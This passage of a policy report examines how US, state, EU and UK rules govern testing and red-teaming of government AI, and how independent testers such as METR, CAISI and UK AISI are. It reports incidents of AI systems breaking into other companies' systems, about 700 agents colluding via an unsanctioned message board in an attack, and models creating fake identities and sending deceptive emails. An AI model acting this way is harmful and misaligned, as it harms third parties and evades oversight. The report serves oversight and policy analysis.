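Much therefore depends on which uses count as high-impact. OMB presumes that some categories do, and an official who disagrees about a particular use must explain why in writing. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued a memo on hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's view that AI probably isn't high-impact when it supports the evaluation of applicants or checks quality before a job offer. That is a defensible reading of "principal basis", but an applicant can still lose the job because an AI summary left out her best qualification, even if a person made the decision.

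An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular high-impact AI system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must reconfirm each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary, as far as law and policy allow.

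The other way is to run a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still follow the usual practices where practicable. OMB does not define "limited", so an agency could plausibly claim the exemption for something as large as the GOV.UK Chat pilots. The exemption makes sense for learning whether an idea works, but a pilot that searches real case files can leak them just as a finished product can. An agency should test for leaks before the pilot starts, even though the memo does not require it.

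### Test data the vendor has not seen

The other replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers buying AI and applies to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025. It drops the demand for red-team results but keeps other parts of the 2024 memo and extends some of them.

| Subject | 2024 memo | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's red-team results | Contracts for general-use generative AI had to require them | No requirement |
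| Test data hidden from the vendor | Where practicable, for AI that affects rights or safety | For AI contracts generally |
| Disclosure of test results | Contracts could not forbid it | Contracts cannot forbid internal disclosure |
| Serious AI incidents | Where practicable, vendors of AI that affects rights or safety had to report them, usually within 72 hours | No equivalent term |
| New AI features | Agencies should require notice in advance | Agencies should consider requiring notice |
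| Trying products before buying | Agencies had to compare general-use products under expected conditions | Agencies must test proposed products as far as practicable |

The rule on hidden data addresses the problem of testing a system on the same data used to improve it. Suppose the licensing agency has 500 old applications with known outcomes. If the contractor gets all 500 to improve the assistant, and the agency then tests it on the same files, a score of 98% may show only that the contractor fitted the assistant to those files. The agency could instead give the contractor 300 and keep 200 for the test. OMB wants the hidden data to resemble the data the system will handle in use, so the 200 should include the blurred scans and missing pages.

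M-25-21 is hard to reconcile with this, since it lets an agency without access to the model send its evaluation data to the vendor. An agency can follow both memos by not reusing any data it sends and keeping a fresh set for the next test. OMB does not mention red-team attacks here, but the same precaution makes sense for them, since a vendor could simply block the wording of the attacks it has seen.

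Under M-25-22, vendors must give agencies the access and time they need for an independent evaluation. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but it must oversee the testing closely and get results detailed enough to verify or, if practicable, reproduce. An evaluation based on the vendor's own testing therefore has little independence. Any AI that an agency runs as an information system, or that a vendor runs for the agency, also needs an authorization to operate before deployment.

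The 2024 memo protected an agency's freedom to disclose its tests and their results. The new memo protects only internal disclosure. This could matter to other agencies, because "internal" could mean within the agency or within the whole government. An agency that wants to share its results should write the right to do so into the contract.

Agencies have been slow to learn from one another's contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, including which contract terms on testing had worked. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start doing so.

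### The December 2025 memo on bias

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), issued on 11 December 2025, again addresses vendors' documents. It carries out an executive order that requires language models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

Agencies must ask vendors of language models for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data (often called a "card"), resources that help users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles. A model card often lists known risks and test scores, which may help a security reviewer, but the developer writes it about its own product.

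M-26-04 mentions red teaming only among the extra information an agency may request, and only as a way to find bias. A vendor could satisfy the memo without testing for prompt injection. However, OMB lets agencies use vendors' documents more broadly when comparing offers, as long as the solicitation makes this an evaluation factor. An agency that wants security test results can therefore ask for them and score vendors on what they provide.

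OMB also acknowledges that many agencies buy models through resellers, which can pass on only what the developer agrees to share. It advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA's new contract clause gives agencies more practical power over a supplier than any of these memos. GSA issued it at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts.

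The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. Such products include chatbots, agents and office software with AI built in. The clause does not apply to tools that a contractor uses only internally. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

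Three of its terms matter most for testing:

- The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses.
- The contractor must give notice within seven calendar days of a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model's performance or truthfulness worse.
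- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

The right to run automated assessments helps when a developer's standard terms forbid attacks on its safeguards. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service. An agency that also wants manual red teaming should say so in the contract, because a vendor could reasonably argue that the clause doesn't cover it. The clause also does not require any testing.

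The notice term is fairly weak because the contractor decides whether a change has made the model materially worse, and a contractor that has just released an upgrade will rarely think it has. Because of the seven-day limit, the agency may also already be using the changed model when the notice arrives. The licensing agency wanted its contractor to report any change of model before making it, and would have to negotiate that separately. A contractor that materially violates the clause must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours.

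The right to suspend is the strongest of the three. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, but the final version has no such limit. An agency that learns of an address leak can switch the assistant off the same day without first proving the contractor is at fault. It can do so only if its staff can work without the assistant, so it needs the fallback plan from its security review.

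Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to drafts of GSA's AI clause, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then exempted fully open models, but not models with only their weights published, from the requirements about foreign control that prime contractors must pass down to their suppliers.

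### Defence and intelligence

OMB's memos exclude national security systems. Congress has dealt with the security of military AI partly through the annual defence authorisation acts, which set policy for the Defense Department.

The act for fiscal year 2024 told the department to develop a bug bounty programme for the foundation models it was bringing into its operations, if Congress provided the money. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Section 1512 of the act for fiscal year 2026 gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy on the security of its AI. The policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering with models, data leakage, model extraction and supply-chain attacks, and must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Section 1513 calls for a framework of security requirements that the department would write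 into its contracts with companies that develop, host or deploy AI for it.

Congress specified the attacks that the military must defend against, while OMB let civilian agencies choose which attacks to defend against. Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to write a policy, but leaves its officials to decide in that policy how often the department must attack a given system and who does it.

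The White House also wants the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a June presidential memorandum calling for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries.

### State laws on developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

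When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require their involvement. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

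New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An audit could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without showing whether the tests were any good. It would still catch a company that published a framework and then ignored it, which no one could detect by reading the framework alone.

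These three laws help agencies indirectly, because the published frameworks and summaries are free to read. But none of them was written for risks like a licensing office leaking someone's home address, which would fall far short of California's threshold of 50 serious injuries.

### The EU AI Act

European Union law explicitly requires some AI developers to red-team their models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

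The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can restrict or recall the model.

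Article 55 does not require outside testers. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for independent external evaluation but allows exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems affect government bodies more. These systems include many used in recruitment and public benefits. Providers must design these systems to withstand attacks such as data poisoning and inputs crafted to cause errors. Most providers may assess their own compliance. A public body that buys such a system must usually assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. A body that develops such a system for its own use must also meet the provider's duties.

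The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems are not yet in force. The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as recruitment and benefits, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, a benefits office in the EU can buy an untested assistant without breaching them, although data protection law and national rules still apply.

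### UK guidance for departments

The UK relies mainly on guidance. The Government Digital Service's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) sets out ten principles for departments, including one on using AI securely. It warns about prompt injection and data poisoning and advises teams to build in technical controls such as content filters.

The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more specific about testing. Developers should have their models and systems tested as part of a security assessment before release, and the organisation operating a system should test it before deployment with the developer's support. The code recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to AI, which is more than OMB asks of a US agency using high-impact AI. The code is voluntary, so a department that ignores it breaks no law, though it may have to explain itself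 to its own security staff or to auditors.

UK AISI helped to red-team GOV.UK Chat even though no statute required it. This shows that the British approach can work when a team is willing, but it works less well for a team that is late and over budget.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must test | Against what | Must the tester be independent? | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
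|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21, high-impact AI | The agency | Expected real-world outcomes | No; an uninvolved colleague reviews the impact assessment | The official who accepts the risk; OMB can ask for proof of compliance | The agency must stop non-compliant use unless it has a waiver |
| OMB M-25-22, purchases | The agency, or the vendor under supervision | Fitness for purpose, on data hidden from the vendor | Only of the vendor, if the agency tests | The agency | The agency can reject the product or use its contract rights |
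| OMB M-26-04, language models | Nobody; the vendor supplies documents | Untruthful or ideologically biased output | No | The agency | The agency can terminate if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
| GSA clause | Nobody; the government may test | Bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | The government does its own assessment | The agency | The agency can suspend use at any time |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1512 | The Defense Department, under its own policy | Attacks specific to AI | The policy decides | The department | The policy decides |
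| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large frontier developers assess their own models | Mainly catastrophic risks | Only in Illinois, for a yearly audit from 2028 | The public sees safety frameworks; states receive incident reports | California and New York can fine developers for breaking the law |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest models | Systemic risks | No, though the voluntary code asks for it | The Commission, on request | Fines, restrictions or recall |
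| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The provider | Errors, faults and attacks | Usually not | National authorities, on request | The provider must correct or withdraw the system |
| UK code of practice | Developers and operators | Security weaknesses | Recommended | The organisations involved | No penalty under the code |

Most of these rules require companies to test or publish, but a bad test result seldom violates them. Under California's law, for example, a developer can report that its model failed a test and release the model anyway, as long as the developer follows its own framework and tells the truth.

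### The dispute over compulsory independent testing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models and that independent auditors should check them. The next year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of large developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which left out the audit requirement.

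Supporters of compulsory outside testing argue that a company should not assess its own systems. They have good evidence. For example, American government testers exploited flaws that OpenAI's engineers had dismissed, and GAO succeeded against all four commercial platforms. Voluntary testing also depends on a company's willingness to cooperate, which may weaken when a competitor is about to release a better model.

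Opponents worry first about delay. When OMB released its 2025 memos, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blamed the slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". His complaint is reasonable for small agencies, where one overworked official may hold up a useful tool for months. But GAO found that agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, while the Biden administration was adding requirements. Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, and the strictest deadlines came only at the end of that period. Still, the increase suggests that the rules had not stopped agencies from adopting AI.

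The fear of licensing is more serious, because anyone with the power to fail a model can use it to punish the model's maker. GSA's clause has already raised this worry. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but still leaves some. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of the clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

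A licence would also go out of date quickly because developers update their models often. A regulator would have to approve either each version, which would be slow, or the company, which would reveal little about the version in use. Large companies could afford the process more easily than small ones. A licensed model can still leak a home address if an agency connects it to every case file.

These objections are strong against making companies wait for official permission, but much weaker against requiring independent testing. A law could require an outsider to attack a system and publish the method and results, while leaving the decision to the official who makes it now. OMB could do this for agencies with a modest change to M-25-21, which already requires a test, an impact assessment and a signature. It could start with high-impact systems that read documents from the public, where the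 risk of prompt injection is greatest, and require at least one tester from outside both the project and the vendor.

This would probably delay a system like the licensing agency's assistant by a few weeks if testers were available, and by much longer if every agency needed them at once. A sensible rule would therefore start with a few systems and expand as the supply of testers grew. Publishing full results could also help attackers, so agencies would have to withhold details of flaws they had not yet fixed.

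The case for mandatory testing is stronger for frontier models, because they could hurt many people who never bought them and cannot protect themselves through a contract. But delay also does more harm, since holding back one release affects every customer. The US government has been working out safety measures with AI companies in private. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reports that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, and that many details remain confidential. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are demanding, or whether a voluntary process has begun to become a licensing requirement in practice.

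## Who does the testing and how independent they are

Outsiders who cannot see a test have to judge it partly by who ran it. A tester is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the result can choose the test, withdraw access, suppress the report or dismiss its author. No organization that tests AI systems fully meets this standard. Most need the developer's permission to get more access than an ordinary customer has, and those that need no permission usually see less.

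| Tester | Mandate | Access | Usual threat model | Client | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Find flaws before and after release | Everything, including the weights | Misuse by the developer's many users; models that disobey | Its employer | A bad result can delay a launch |
| Hired specialist | Whatever the contract specifies | Whatever the client grants | Whatever worries the client | The developer or agency that pays | Wants the next contract |
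| Non-profit evaluator | Its own research mission | What the developer agrees to share | Models that escape human control | Its donors and the public | A harsh report may cost it access |
| National institute | Assess frontier models for the government | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | Cyber, biological and chemical attacks | Its government | Needs developers' goodwill, and its government wants a strong AI industry |
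| Intelligence agency | Protect national security and spy on foreign powers | Unreleased models and secret knowledge of attackers | Hacking by states and criminals | The national leadership and the military | May want to use the capabilities it finds |
| Auditor | Compare conduct with rules or promises | Records and staff | Broken promises more than attacks | Whoever commissions the audit | May go easy on a body that pays it |
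| Legislature's watchdog | Check how government programmes and policies work | Agency records, and products as any customer sees them | Harms that worry legislators | The legislature | Legislators influence its choice of topics |

### Testers whom the developer pays

Developers' own teams know the most about a model. They can examine its weights and unreleased versions, and work with the engineers who will repair it. But the managers who receive their findings also want to launch the product. Insiders can make honest mistakes too, as OpenAI's engineers did when they dismissed the agent flaws that American government testers later exploited.

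A hired specialist brings a fresh view, but the client decides what the specialist tests and usually who reads the report. If the licensing agency let its contractor choose and pay the red team, the testers would be reporting to the company whose work they were criticising.

Specialist testers also make mistakes. In the summer of 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model gained unintended internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, relays a report that the outside testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment. Irregular called this the same type of misconfiguration that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. The distinction between a misconfiguration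 and a sandbox escape is useful to engineers, but Irregular also had an interest in making it.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and developers' claims about them. On 20 October 2026 it published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

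METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability protects people only until the developer releases a more capable model, and Anthropic released stronger models in November.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

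An outside reviewer with this kind of access can check whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence, and can warn readers when the unpublished evidence is less favourable. Readers still can't inspect the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's interpretation. METR also had to work from evidence that Anthropic had gathered with methods METR distrusted, and no reviewer can conclude that risk is low from a test that might have missed a high risk.

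Outside reviewers do better at investigating incidents that have already happened. In an August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR could analyse the agents' recorded messages and actions, but a hidden tendency that a model has not yet acted on may leave no record.

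### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR's work depends partly on what developers' staff will tell it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals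 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Outsiders would have to see the messages and the rule to decide whether the dismissals were fair. Whoever was right, other employees may now tell evaluators less. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to a private evaluator. A written agreement on what staff may tell an evaluator, signed before the work begins, would protect the staff and the company's legitimate secrets.

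### CAISSI's agreements with five developers

The US government has its own testers at CAISI, part of NIST. CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

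The agreements let the government evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do other research with the developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by May, including evaluations of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model could do.

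CAISI draws on experts from several agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it convenes. Evaluators from across the government can take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where specialists can use secret knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers without making it public.

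All of this is voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major US frontier lab now took part, but the five signatories did not include Meta. A Meta model broke into another company's systems that summer.

CAISI also has two roles that can conflict. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised it in 2025, he made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). It therefore has to maintain good relations with the developers it examines, which may help its testers get deeper access but also gives them a reason to be tactful in public.

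### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave intelligence officials a larger role in testing. He had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive difference was that the signed order cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create a framework and a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities. The process includes a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA and White House officials.

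Under the framework, a developer may:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait considerably longer. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, while CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking might therefore never count as covered.

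The order says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits officials' powers under section 3 but not under other laws. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model the same month.

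Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan. That overstates the order, which lets any developer decline. But developers know what happened to Anthropic, so they are less free to decline than the wording suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine had already asked whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions.

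### NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to catch an error. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model reaches customers without a review. If it is too low, a harmless model may be held back for a month, and neither the developer's competitors nor the public could tell that the delay was a mistake.

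The order divides the work somewhat more than this objection implies. The Treasury and CISA share responsibility for developing the benchmark, and NSA's director must consult others before making a determination. But the people he consults all serve the same administration, and he can make the determination without their agreement.

NSA is a sensible choice in other ways. It knows more than almost anyone about how skilled attackers work, and developers would find it harder to aim just below a secret threshold. But secrecy makes it harder to notice when a test has become too easy. UK AISI's cyber ranges went from unbeaten to routinely beaten within months, and the public knows this only because UK AISI published the results.

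NSA also has a conflict of interest that the other testers do not. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a model unusually good at hacking is both a threat and a tool for it. Early access could give NSA several weeks with such a model before hospitals and banks can use it to find their own weaknesses. The order calls for requirements on how the government may use the models it receives, but outsiders don't know what they are.

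The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors to check the evaluation standards and government agencies to keep the final decision. Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would go further by putting oversight in a civilian-led federal framework, where, she argues, people can see and question it.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Representatives of several large companies discussed it at the White House on 4 August. Small developers, customers and outside researchers had to rely on leaks.

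According to the accounts Nolan collected, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Officials from several agencies review each model in a high-security environment, log all access and limit its use by the developer's own employees. Limiting employees' use would address a gap, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

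The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Reviewing them before release would be especially valuable, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. But many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are unlikely to submit them to the US government. Some American open-weight developers fear losing customers to closed models that seem to have official approval.

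Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes what it sees as abuses of presidential power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is choosing, without legislation or oversight, which companies may release products and which customers get them. The group supports rigorous testing but wants to know how officials decide.

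In September the two sides struck an agreement on the request. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, it told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of them:

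| Records | Date in 2026 | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, seven pages | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law and privileged advice |
| A draft executive order, which the government cites on its legal authority | 24 May | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

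The government released none of the records, but the index shows that officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before the date on the written framework. The government also said that it derived the list of partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that a company's chance of early access may depend partly on whether it already buys from the right developer.

The government's national security claim is hard to assess. Constantin reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The government now says that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Details of how NSA measures hacking ability could plausibly do so, but it is less obvious why every sentence about who may apply, how long a review takes and how a developer can challenge a decision would. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents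 it reviewed.

### CAISSI's leaders and its missing reports

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware noted that its main work stayed much the same. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

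The centre has changed leaders more often than it has changed its name. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and removed him within days. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over late that month and left in July. Mitchell (2026) and Axios (2026) reported that he had resigned, which the Commerce Department confirmed. In a letter to the department, Representative Ro Khanna cited public reports that the White House had ousted both men and asked for the reasons by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting director since Fall left.

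The centre had also stopped publishing its findings. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. The concern was that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. By the end of the month, Senator Ted Budd had raised the reported instruction with two White House officials in a published letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The reports had still not resumed in November.

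Agencies can no longer look up what the government found about their suppliers' models. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped to build a weapon could help someone repeat it. But the centre could withhold those details and still publish its methods, the models it tested and its general conclusions.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's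 leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs because its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

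There is some case for keeping testers close to the White House, which is already deciding how and when powerful models reach customers, because testers who can explain their results to the people making those decisions are more likely to influence them. But an informal arrangement is a poor way to achieve this, because it leaves no clear record of who asked for a test or who changed a conclusion. The new reporting line is not evidence that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out if someone did, because the centre no longer publishes anything they could compare with other tests.

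The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. It too answers to the president, but a manufacturer or a university can check its work.

### The British and European testers

UK AISI is formally no more independent than CAISI. Both are part of government departments and depend on developers' cooperation. The UK government has commercial interests too, since Anthropic's model powers GOV.UK Chat and ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain.

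The main difference is that UK AISI still publishes its results, even when they are embarrassing. It disclosed that models in its own cybersecurity tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, tried to manipulate software maintainers there and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it admitted that it did not fully understand why they had acted against real targets. Its openness about its own mistakes makes its other reports easier to believe.

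The two institutes also work together. Khanna's letter cites their preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When a developer publishes a model's weights, testers can download and examine the model without permission, so they depend much less on the developer's goodwill than they do with a closed American model.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to show it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. A developer cannot lawfully refuse this access while it sells the model in the EU, whereas it can end a voluntary arrangement with UK AISI or CAISI.

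These enforcement powers are only four months old, and a legal right to access does not guarantee a good test. A developer that cooperates willingly may explain how its safeguards work and supply a version without them, while one that is forced to cooperate may hand over only what the law requires. The AI Office also has a conflict of interest, because the Commission wants Europe's AI industry to grow. For now, UK AISI has published more test results for agencies to use, while the AI Office has more power over a developer that stops cooperating.

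### Auditors and watchdogs

An auditor's independence depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. If the developers covered by Illinois's audit requirement choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do with accountants, the auditors will have some of the same incentives as hired red teams.

Testers that work for a legislature are the most independent of developers. GAO works for Congress, so the four AI companies it tested covertly could not choose the scenarios or stop it from publishing.

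Watchdogs can usually only recommend changes. The New York City Comptroller is elected and does not need the mayor's approval to conduct audits, but the city was free to reject the comptroller's recommendations about its business chatbot. The chatbot was taken offline only after a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office.

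## Skills, time and money, and how they differ across government bodies

An independent tester can still miss the address leak in the licensing agency's assistant if she has never attacked a search component or has only a day for the test. A competent exercise needs several kinds of expertise, and few people have them all.

### What a competent exercise needs

| Need | Use at the licensing agency | What can go wrong without it |
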